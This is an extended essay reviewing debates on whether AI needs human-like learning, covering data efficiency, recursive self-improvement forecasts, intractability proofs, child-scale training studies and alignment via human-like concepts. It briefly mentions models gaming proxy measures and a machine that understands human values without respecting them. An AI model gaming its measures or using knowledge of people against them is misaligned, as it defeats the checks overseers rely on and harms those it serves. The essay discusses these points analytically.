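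For the saxophone, he proposed writing a program that makes a robot play it. The Claude Fable 5 agent that wrote its own chess program did much the same. The next student in the queue inherits a robot that can already play, which is far better than inheriting written notes. This approach fails when nobody can turn the skill into a program, which may be the case for knowing which joke to cut from an interview.

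Patel used the saxophone example again in August 2026, and still held that AI limited to written notes could not do whole jobs as well as people. On 13 November, he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Now he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

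Patel doesn't think anybody has solved the learning problem, although the new date alone might suggest it. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

Patel has changed his mind about whether automated researchers could solve AI's learning problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build a general learner. By June 2026, he was describing this as the AI companies' plan, in which they would first automate AI research and then have the automated researchers fix the models' need for so much data. In November, he expected something close to that plan to work.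 He argues that models can become very good at AI research while remaining worse than people at most other things, because AI research has many goals that a computer can check. The models would then make as much progress in about a year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be "generally capable in the way that humans are".

So Patel thinks that machines can do AI research without solving the learning problem first, and that solving it for most other jobs will be left to those machines. He assumes that an AI video editor will be able to learn on the job sooner than he used to think, so his forecast is not evidence that the editor can do without that ability.

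Opinions differ on whether automated researchers would succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who appears in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI research is automated. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives only about a 20% chance that better AI research will set off an explosion of progress before 2029, and doubts that a fixed supply of computers and real data can support ten years of progress in six months. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, accepts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years, but thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes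 a position in between, that missing data would slow an explosion of progress but not stop it.

A listener, Cindy Wu, objected to Patel that before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures the ability and that models can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. The reply is clever because it makes learning itself something a computer can check. But GPT-6 Astra has already come close to a perfect score in one set-up of ARC-AGI-3, which tests roughly that, and Patel still can't use GPT-6 as an editor. Either nobody has written the better measure yet, or learning a game is too different from learning a job.

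### What machines did in 2026 without learning like people

The achievements of 2026 refute the broad claim that systems trained once on huge datasets can't do original intellectual work. In the autumn, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. AI has also resolved hundreds of other important questions in mathematics and computer science, including a famous one about how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one unit apart. Three years earlier, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

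None of these systems went through anything like a childhood. Patel attributes their success to enormous persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. His reply seems right about usefulness, but it doesn't resolve Byrnes's doubt about long chains of new concepts, because a proof may need great ingenuity but few concepts that are new to the model.

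The figures on AI research are almost as striking:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that its model Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.
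- At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

These numbers are less clear evidence than the proofs. Spending measures how much the models are used, and a researcher can spend $7,000 a day on mediocre experiments. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, LessWrong writer invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to go public and had an interest in showing acceleration, and that METR had to redact important data. The writer still concludes that a crude form of self-improvement has begun. So the evidence that models can do a lot of research without learning as people do seems solid, although the exact amount is uncertain.

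The evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. In Apple's simulated offices, even one of the stronger set-ups failed about a quarter of its rounds. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also says current AI is worse than people "at almost everything", because well-defined coding is a small part of the software business, which is a small part of the economy. In June he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The same model can produce good proofs and mediocre editing, and that difference needs explaining.

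### Work that nobody can replay

One explanation is that a computer can check answers in mathematics and coding, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. But this can't be the whole explanation. It is also easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, and Patel was puzzled that models had improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding.

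He answers that a task must be *grindable* as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a broken program to fix, then reset the copies and start again, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will block them. Companies get around this by building imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour, though AI may soon be able to build them. Other causes probably contribute. Models see less good material about using screens, and an hour of video takes up about as much of the context window as a million tokens of text. The comparison is still suggestive, because it separates being grindable from being checkable, which always go together in mathematics.

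Care, teaching and management are hard to practise in this way. Suppose a teacher has two ways of explaining fractions, one that works for 60% of pupils and another that works for 70% (the numbers are invented). A researcher would need about 350 pupils for each method, or about 24 classes of 30 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A coding agent could make 700 attempts at a bug in an afternoon. A quiz at the end of the lesson is also only a proxy, because the teacher cares whether the child still likes mathematics at sixteen.

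When a patient with dementia refuses to wash, the carer has one attempt that morning. The bathroom may be cold, or the patient may be frightened or dislike the carer, but it would be cruel to try six approaches in a row to find out why. A manager who reorganises a team does it once, sees the results months later, and can't tell how much came from the reorganisation and how much from a new competitor. Patel gives similar examples, such as winning court cases, running election campaigns and building a company.

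There are ways around this that don't involve learning like a person. A tutoring system used in thousands of schools could collect data from 700 pupils in a morning and find what works on average faster than any teacher could, but it would still have to discover why a particular pupil has stopped trying. Companies can also build practice versions of professional work. Invertedpassion describes how a data company hires an expert in a field such as cross-border buyouts to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, which AI developers buy and use for training. Medical schools do something similar when they hire actors to play patients. However, experts can only write criteria for what they can put into words, and premise 2 is about what people leave unwritten.

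A more speculative approach is to let the machine build its own practice world, which Patel calls *dreaming*. Patel thinks that if EfficientZero, a game-playing program, and a human novice each had two hours with a new Atari game, the program would probably win, because it plays dozens of imagined moves for each real one. It needs little real experience because it rehearses far more than a person could. But a family is much harder to simulate correctly than an Atari game, and a robot that rehearsed with a wrong idea of why the patient refuses to wash would get better at the wrong response.

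The AI companies are betting that none of this will be needed, because a model trained on enough checkable tasks will also learn to handle uncheckable ones within a single session. As Patel says, this is an open empirical question. If the bet fails, AI will probably become useful in these jobs one part at a time, handling medication records, marking and shift rotas long before it can be trusted with patients, pupils or quarrels between colleagues. Schools and hospitals may then be tempted to define these jobs as only the parts AI does well.

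### Should machines resemble people at all?

Some critics think AI shouldn't be made to resemble people even where that is possible. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for this view in 2022, when he described the "Turing trap". He argued that machines that imitate people tend to replace them, while machines that do what people can't tend to make people more valuable. In his thought experiment, an inventor in ancient Greece automates every job of the time, from herding sheep to making pottery. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aircraft, because most of the progress since then came from doing new things. The trap is also political, because workers whom machines can replace lose the bargaining power they would need to change their situation.

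Proponents of human-like learning can answer that the trap depends on what a machine does, not on how it learned. AlphaFold is unlike any person and helps biologists, while a chatbot trained on text can replace a copywriter. An assistant that learns how its user works might be that user's ideal complement. This is a fair reply, but Patel's account of office work weakens it. If people are useful mainly because they get better on the job, a machine that did the same would be a much closer substitute for an employee than today's models are. Patel also expects dropping such a system to be like firing someone with months of knowledge about the organisation, so its supplier could charge a great deal. The worry about bargaining power would then apply to employers as well as workers.

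A second objection is to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the field's single goal. In a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north star". They argue that researchers disagree about what the term means, so pursuing it together hides their disagreements, makes claims of progress hard to test, and makes choices about values look technical. They recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and giving more people a say in choosing them.

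This objection applies to Voss and Jovanović, who want human-like learning because they want AGI. It mostly doesn't apply to Langley, whose list of features is specific enough to test. Proponents can also reply that somebody has to pay for specific goals, and the economics of copying favour tasks that millions of customers share. Companies may never find it worthwhile to build a product for a family with an unusual illness or a language with few speakers. A machine that could learn whatever its owner showed it would let that family choose the goal.

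The editors of the 2026 theory-of-mind workshop papers raised a third doubt, that human-like social intelligence may be the wrong aim. Few people, for example, would want a carer's robot to sulk. The best reply is that, as Ying and colleagues expect, people find it easier to work with a machine whose reasoning they can predict. A nurse who knows roughly how a robot will misunderstand an instruction can phrase it better. But this is an argument for predictable behaviour, which a robot could learn from reading about people, written rules or a few weeks on the ward.

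## Is human-like learning attainable?

If AI must learn like people to serve them, then human-centric AI is possible only if machines can learn that way. A few researchers claim to have shown that they can't, one group by a mathematical proof. Researchers who reject the proof still have to explain why a language model is trained on many thousands of times as many words as a child hears.

### The Ingenia theorem

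Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. (Guest is the cognitive scientist who wants to judge AI by its effect on people's own abilities.) Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in far better conditions than any real company. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any present or future learning method, and a program that does the job is certain to exist.

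The data are pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it, such as a wet morning and fetching a jacket. Ingenia draws these pairs from a distribution *D* that covers how people behave, then has to find a program *A*, no bigger than some size *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains the ones people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction is the success rate of picking at random. If a robot can do 1,000 things and people might do ten of them on a wet morning, random picking succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as the description gets longer, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia also needs only a small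 chance of finding such a program, and that chance can shrink under the same limit.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. A method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps when *n* is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would keep a computer that does a billion steps a second busy for 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that almost certainly have none. (Nobody has proved that they have none, but few computer scientists doubt it.)

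The proof borrows a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Imagine a box that produces strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that is either 0 or 1. Somebody promises that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin. It sounds easy to find out which, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

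1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Give it the strings from the box as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it several times, and test each program it produces on fresh strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if Hirahara's result holds, so the fast learning method can't exist.

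Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They say that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them up would be a fast way to build the whole, which they argue is impossible. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and deny only that anyone can reproduce it in practice. If they are right, people who want machines to learn the way children do, from human examples, face the same obstacle as the makers of language models.

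### A flaw in the second step

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the meaning of *D* changes partway through the proof. At the start, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but by the second step it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones unrelated to people.

Suppose a family decided who wears a jacket by running the date through a secret cipher. No robot could learn that rule by watching, but real families don't decide this way. A learning method could work well on real families and fail on this one, and the proof rules out only methods that work on both. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, a result computer scientists have known in roughly this form since the 1980s.

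Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the proof would imply that machines can't learn to classify those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even imply that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar result from 1992. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the right weights for a network with only two hidden units and one output is, in the worst case, as hard as the hardest problems in that same family. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because the data they use in practice are not the worst case.

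Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound, arguing that real engineers face a harder problem than Ingenia does. Guerzhoy replies that although they made the problem easier in some ways, they made it harder by requiring the method to work on arbitrary data.

Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. One could try to find a part of it that can't be learned. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and a learner that never sees the key can't predict the result. But a housekeeping robot could do its job without predicting encrypted messages. A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive biases*, the assumptions built into a learning method. Neural networks for images learn quickly partly because their design assumes that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in the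 picture. The right biases might make human behaviour learnable, even if a search without them would take impractically long.

Children seem to have such biases. They come to behave like people after a few years of experience, and van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that children's thinking is computation. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst imaginable data, children couldn't learn it either. Engineers may still not find the biases children are born with, and Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown the problem to be tractable.

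The dispute has changed little since. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article from June 2026, warns psychologists that the field of AI has a history of mistaking its products for theories of the mind, or for minds. It still relies on the theorem to claim that these products are decoys.

The theorem also covers only how the work grows as situations get more complicated, not how hard any particular situation is. GPT-4.5's success at predicting American norms therefore doesn't refute it. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to predict whether a robot will cope with a particular family's kitchen.

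### Bodies and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted it for a different reason. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he argued that human skill comes from having a body and growing up among people, and that rules can't capture it. With his brother Stuart, he described how people learn to drive. A beginner changes gear at the speed the instructor specified. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, without thinking of a rule, so an engineer who writes down the rules gets only the beginner's version of the skill.

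This was a good forecast of what would happen to projects such as Cyc, but it is a weaker argument against neural networks, which don't need people to supply their rules. Dreyfus saw the problem and answered that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of which things are alike, and that this sense depends on human bodies and needs. A tree stump looks nothing like a cushion, but a tired walker sees both as seats. Language models have apparently absorbed a lot of this sense from the writing of people with bodies, since any of them can tell you that a tired walker could sit on a stump.

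Robots give Dreyfus more support. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet robots still can't do complicated open-ended work. The arm is evidently good enough, because it works when a person controls it. The person brings a lifetime of reaching for things, which is Dreyfus's point, though this doesn't show that a machine could never get the equivalent.

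In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping claim, defending their earlier book's thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models. Nobody can adequately model a complex system such as a person living among other people, they say, because such systems never settle into a stable state and their behavior depends on context and history.

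Their central technical term is *non-ergodic*. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens in one case over time. They take an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the gamble looks profitable. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If players start with $100, their expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, because a few get extremely lucky, but the typical player has about 50 cents left.

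They add that training minimises a model's average error on past data, so even an excellent training score doesn't guarantee good results later. Good results carry over only if later data come from the same distribution, and in human life the distribution changes.

The observation is right, but "no guarantee" does not mean "impossible". Nobody can guarantee that a new housemate will cope when the family's routine changes, yet most do. Sutton and Javed at Oak Lab also start from the fact that the world changes, and they conclude that machines should keep learning, which is at least as reasonable as giving up.

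Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer to the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical object. The simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it, and nobody can measure that. But hardly anyone proposes to build an assistant by copying a brain particle by particle.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues against Landgrebe and Smith's book that a machine can produce the same results as a person without going through the same steps, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. The machine also doesn't have to match any particular person, only to fall within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has offered.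 Rapaport adds that they rule out only the kinds of model that mathematicians now know. The complex-systems experts they cite think that such systems are algorithmic.

Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising test scores. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing on a popular programming benchmark and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also recite the reference solutions. This is a fair complaint about benchmarks, but a model can't have memorised the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because nobody had one. In a footnote they concede that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully, which may be all that a company that wants software needs.

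### How many words a child hears

Nobody has shown that human-like learning is impossible for a machine. Researchers usually measure how far away it is by the number of words a machine learns from.

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, the total by the age of 18 is

2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 197 million words.

The leading models train on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is a little shorter than a word on average, but that hardly matters here. The ratio depends on which end of the range one picks:

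| Tokens in training | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel writes that the difference is close to a million-fold, which requires a figure from the upper part of the range. But 2,000 words an hour is a high estimate. In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families and found that young children heard about 2,150 words an hour in professional households but only about 620 in households on welfare. A child who hears 600 words an hour reaches about 59 million by 18 and still learns to talk. The true ratio could be anything from 50,000 to a few million, which is enormous even at the low end.

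The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model, unlike the child, is learning law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Patel also counts the child's sights and other sensations as tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, which brings the ratio down to roughly a thousand. The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a child's sensory stream may be as large as a leading model's whole training set. But people born blind, or deaf and blind, are about as clever as anyone else, as both Patel and Steven Byrnes point out. This objection is hard to answer, and it implies that the amount people see can't be the main reason they learn quickly.

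### What evolution supplied

The standard reply is that people start with prior knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much that knowledge matters. They took a simple video game with ladders, monsters and a key, and disguised the objects so that a ladder, for example, no longer looked like one. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the main visual cues were hidden, and many resorted to memorising moves. A learning program tested on a related game was largely unaffected when similar cues were removed, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

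So a good part of the speed with which people learn a game comes from knowledge they already have. It is less clear that this knowledge evolved, because keys and ladders are much too recent for that. Players must have learned about them in childhood, which leaves open how children learn so much so quickly.

Patel argues that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each. A model with five trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up five terabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. Evolution could instead have stored a good way of learning and some guidance on what to pay attention to, which takes far less space. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the guidance matters most, in the form of inborn rewards such as curiosity and social approval. Some evidence for this comes from games. In Montezuma's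 Revenge, an ordinary learning program almost never stumbles on a reward and so learns nothing. DeepMind's Agent57, which also earned rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on that game and 56 other Atari games.

On Patel's podcast in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people and called this a very fundamental problem. He doubts that evolution fully explains the gap. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so people may well have a head start in those skills. But mathematics and programming are new, and people still learn them from far less practice than models need. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning.

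Patel similarly observes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a model that has read most of the internet still needs huge amounts of expert material for each new skill. A student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning attempts it hundreds or thousands of times.

This is true of learning in the weights, but learning from the current input is different. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a leading model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming tool after reading the manual once. A model can be as quick as a person to learn small additions to what it already knows, but it loses them when the conversation ends.

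Could bigger models close the rest of the gap? The brain has over 100 trillion connections, many times the number of weights in the largest models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A / *N*^α + B / *D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. More weights shrink only the middle term. For a model that divides its computing budget between size and data in the most efficient way, making *N* infinite would reduce the data needed for the same error by a factor of

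(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. Even an infinitely large model would therefore shrink a gap of at least 10,000-fold by only a factor of ten. But the formula describes only one way of training. Developers have rarely tried to save data, because text was cheap and adding more usually helped.

### Learning from a child's share of data

Some researchers have studied what a machine can learn from a human amount of experience. The largest effort is BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child has heard about 100 million by the age of 12. Much of the training text the organisers provide is transcribed speech, including conversations with children.

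The winning entry in 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in gaps. After training on 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence out of two about 86% of the time ("The cats annoy Tim", not "The cats annoys Tim"). On basic knowledge of the world, it scored about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. These questions are as simple as whether a piano in front of Ali ends up on his left or right when he turns left. Training on as many words as a child encounters seems to be enough to learn a lot of grammar but not much common sense.

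The methods that worked were not especially childlike. Many teams in 2023 gave their models simple sentences first and harder ones later, as parents are said to do with children, and mostly gained nothing. In 2024 no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Scores tended to rise with computing power, and some early entries trained on the same text hundreds of times. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes, which is still more than the single pass a child gets.

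Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on the experience of one child, Sam, who wore a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They extracted 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of Sam's waking life in that period. The network learned to give matching codes to frames and words that occurred together, and different codes to those that didn't. It started with no knowledge of language and no built-in concept of an object.

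In a test published in *Science* in 2024, the network was given a word such as "ball" and had to pick the matching picture out of four. It was right 61.6% of the time over 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, got 66.7% on the same test. The child's-eye network's accuracy fell to 34.7% with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked nothing like Sam's house.

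The study shows that a machine can learn some first words just by tracking what occurs together, which many psychologists had doubted. The network had help that Sam did not, because adults had already turned the sound into separate written words, but it could not point and ask as Sam could. A toddler who knows "ball" will recognise a ball in a shop or a picture book, but the network was weakest at this kind of recognition.

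Later work has added evidence on both sides. In 2025 Xueyi Ke and colleagues found units in Vong's network that respond to kinds of object it had never learned a word for. The BabyView project, led by Bria Long, collected 493 hours of sharper video from many more children. Models improved with more of this video, but they remained worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially at vision.

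Machines have learned as fast as people in narrower tasks. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum wrote a program that was shown a single example of an unfamiliar letter and then had to find the same letter among 20 drawings. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. The program started with the strong assumption that a letter is a series of pen strokes. EfficientZero V2, the successor of the game-playing program that Patel admires, gets two hours with each Atari game. According to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, its median score is 1.29 times the human one, though it still does badly at games that need long exploration. Its imagined practice reduces the experience it needs but uses more computing power, and according to the same post, most future reductions will probably come this way.

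### Machines built to learn like people

A few groups have tried to reproduce human-like learning as a whole instead of one ability. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner at Carnegie Mellon University, started reading the web in January 2010 and ran continuously for years. It used the facts it had collected to find more facts, and by 2018 it held about 120 million beliefs with varying degrees of confidence. Early on, it classified internet cookies as baked goods. Because people delete both cookies and files, it then began to classify computer files as baked goods too, and its developers had to intervene. A system that builds on what it has learned also builds on its mistakes, and NELL had no everyday conversations in which someone would have corrected them.

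Rosie, from John Laird's group at the University of Michigan, comes closer to the learning that Langley describes. It runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s and stores skills as if-then rules. When no rule determines what to do next, Soar treats this as a smaller problem to solve and saves the solution as a new rule, which it applies directly the next time. An instructor teaches Rosie a game in simple English by explaining the legal moves and the goal, and answers its questions about words it doesn't know. Rosie has learned around sixty games and puzzles this way, including tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, and it can reuse a word from one game in the next.

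Rosie learns on the spot from one lesson and keeps what it learns. But its world consists of things like blocks on a table and a few rooms. Engineers supplied its basic actions and much of its grammar, and it has no knowledge of subjects such as weddings or garlic unless someone explains them.

Voss and Jovanović write that Voss's Aigo project produced prototypes for 20 years, along with several commercial versions for conversation. The early prototypes could see, hear and touch in a simulated world. The 2023 system worked only with language and started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red". It stores facts in a custom-built network of linked concepts. The company says this network can answer a million look-ups in under half a second, compared with more than twelve minutes for a standard database.

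The same paper says that this kind of AI should have as little fixed, hand-written behaviour as possible, but lists replacing Aigo's rule systems and hard-coded functions as work still to do. Its roadmap runs from "High School" through "Graduate" to full AGI. Aigo easily won the company's own test, which measured recall of simple statements. Such recall is useful for an assistant but falls far short of what Voss and Jovanović require for general intelligence. The claim that TongTong, the simulated girl from Beijing, performs like a child of three or four is still based on its makers' own test.

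Few people adopted these systems, partly because of money. Small teams built them while companies spent billions on language models, so the record is weak evidence that the approach can't work. A more basic problem is that these systems need prior knowledge to learn quickly. A person who teaches Rosie a task has to define every term that Rosie lacks, and a customer who wants a kitchen robot won't spend a month teaching it about household objects such as cupboards. Language models already have this kind of everyday knowledge. Voss and Jovanović also insist that off-the-shelf components won't do, which makes it difficult for anyone else to use or improve a part of the design.

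Both camps have begun to borrow from each other. Voss and Jovanović planned to use language models to help prepare Aigo's lessons. Laird's colleagues James Kirk and Robert Wray went further and connected a Soar agent to GPT-3 for jobs such as tidying a kitchen. When the agent can't determine where something goes, it prompts the language model for several suggestions, discards those it can't interpret or that don't fit the objects in front of it, and prompts for better ones. It learns the task from that one occasion. In their published experiments, the agent completed 77% to 94% of the tasks without help, and all of them when a person was there to answer yes or no.

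## Would AI that learned like humans be better aligned with them?

A robot that learned a family's habits perfectly could still use that knowledge against the family. Some supporters of human-like learning hope it would also prevent this, because a machine that came to understand the world roughly as a child does might come to value what people value. Researchers use the term *alignment* for how well an AI's aims and behaviour fit what people intend and value.

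The hope that learning like humans would make AI better aligned with them combines a claim about concepts with a claim about motives. A machine that sorts the world into the same categories as people might need only a few examples to learn what they mean by "private" or "unfair". But it could understand privacy without respecting it, just as con artists share their victims' concepts and use them to cheat.

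### Sorting the world as people do

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist run an experiment. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would learn little because the two think about the materials so differently.

To measure such differences, the researchers use questions like "Is a dog more like a wolf than like a trout?" They infer an image model's answers from its *representations*, the lists of numbers it produces for pictures. Two pictures count as similar for the model if their numbers are close.

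Suppose a teacher can describe a new object only by answering such questions, and a student would have answered a fraction ε of them differently. Each answer then gives the student at most this much useful information, in bits:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If they never disagree, each answer gives the student one bit of information. If they disagree on 10% of questions, each answer gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. At 30% the student needs more than eight times as many, and at 50% the answers give no information. Past 50% they become informative again, because a student who disagrees 90% of the time can reverse every answer and learn as fast as one who disagrees 10% of the time. The formula predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at 50% disagreement.

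Sucholutsky and Griffiths checked this on 491 image models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The five models that agreed most with people were the best at learning new kinds of object from a few examples, and the five that agreed least did better than five in the middle. The pattern was similar for recognising familiar objects in difficult pictures:

| Type of picture | Most human-like models | Middle | Least human-like models |
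|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool image models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps make the effect look bigger than it is. After the researchers corrected for how well each model classified ordinary photographs, the correlations for difficult pictures were only 0.11 to 0.24. The formula may also make the right prediction for the wrong reason. In the formula, a model very unlike humans learns well by reversing people's judgments, but the real models least like humans more likely sort pictures in some other way that happens to work.

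Human-like concepts are one good way for a model to learn from few examples, but not the only one. A very unhuman model could even get worse at this if it became slightly more human-like. Sucholutsky and Griffiths say that for subjects such as protein folding, a model should match the laws of physics instead of human intuition.

### From concepts to values

Human concepts apply more naturally to values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) describes a robot that steals candy and gets a mild penalty. The robot should conclude that other kinds of theft are wrong too, without having to try them.

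Their experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and loyalty, and other people rated how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose an action and received a score based on people's ratings. It practised on 25 actions for 1,000 rounds, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25. Each version of the program used a different language model to measure how similar the actions were.

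A simplified calculation shows why that sense matters. Suppose the program has learned that stealing the quarter scores 10 and paying for a coffee scores 70, and it has to guess the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver. (The scores and similarities here are invented.) If it considers the refusal 90% like the theft and 10% like the coffee, it predicts

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16.

If it compares actions by the length of their descriptions, the taxi sentence is closer to the coffee sentence. With weights of 30% and 70%, it would predict 52, and the driver would not be paid.

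Wynn and colleagues found that a program chose about 18 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds with new actions when it used people's own similarity ratings, and about 438 when it used similarity based on length. Language models that agreed more closely with people's similarity ratings also tended to score better on new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. The benefit did not extend to judging how difficult an action was, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it.

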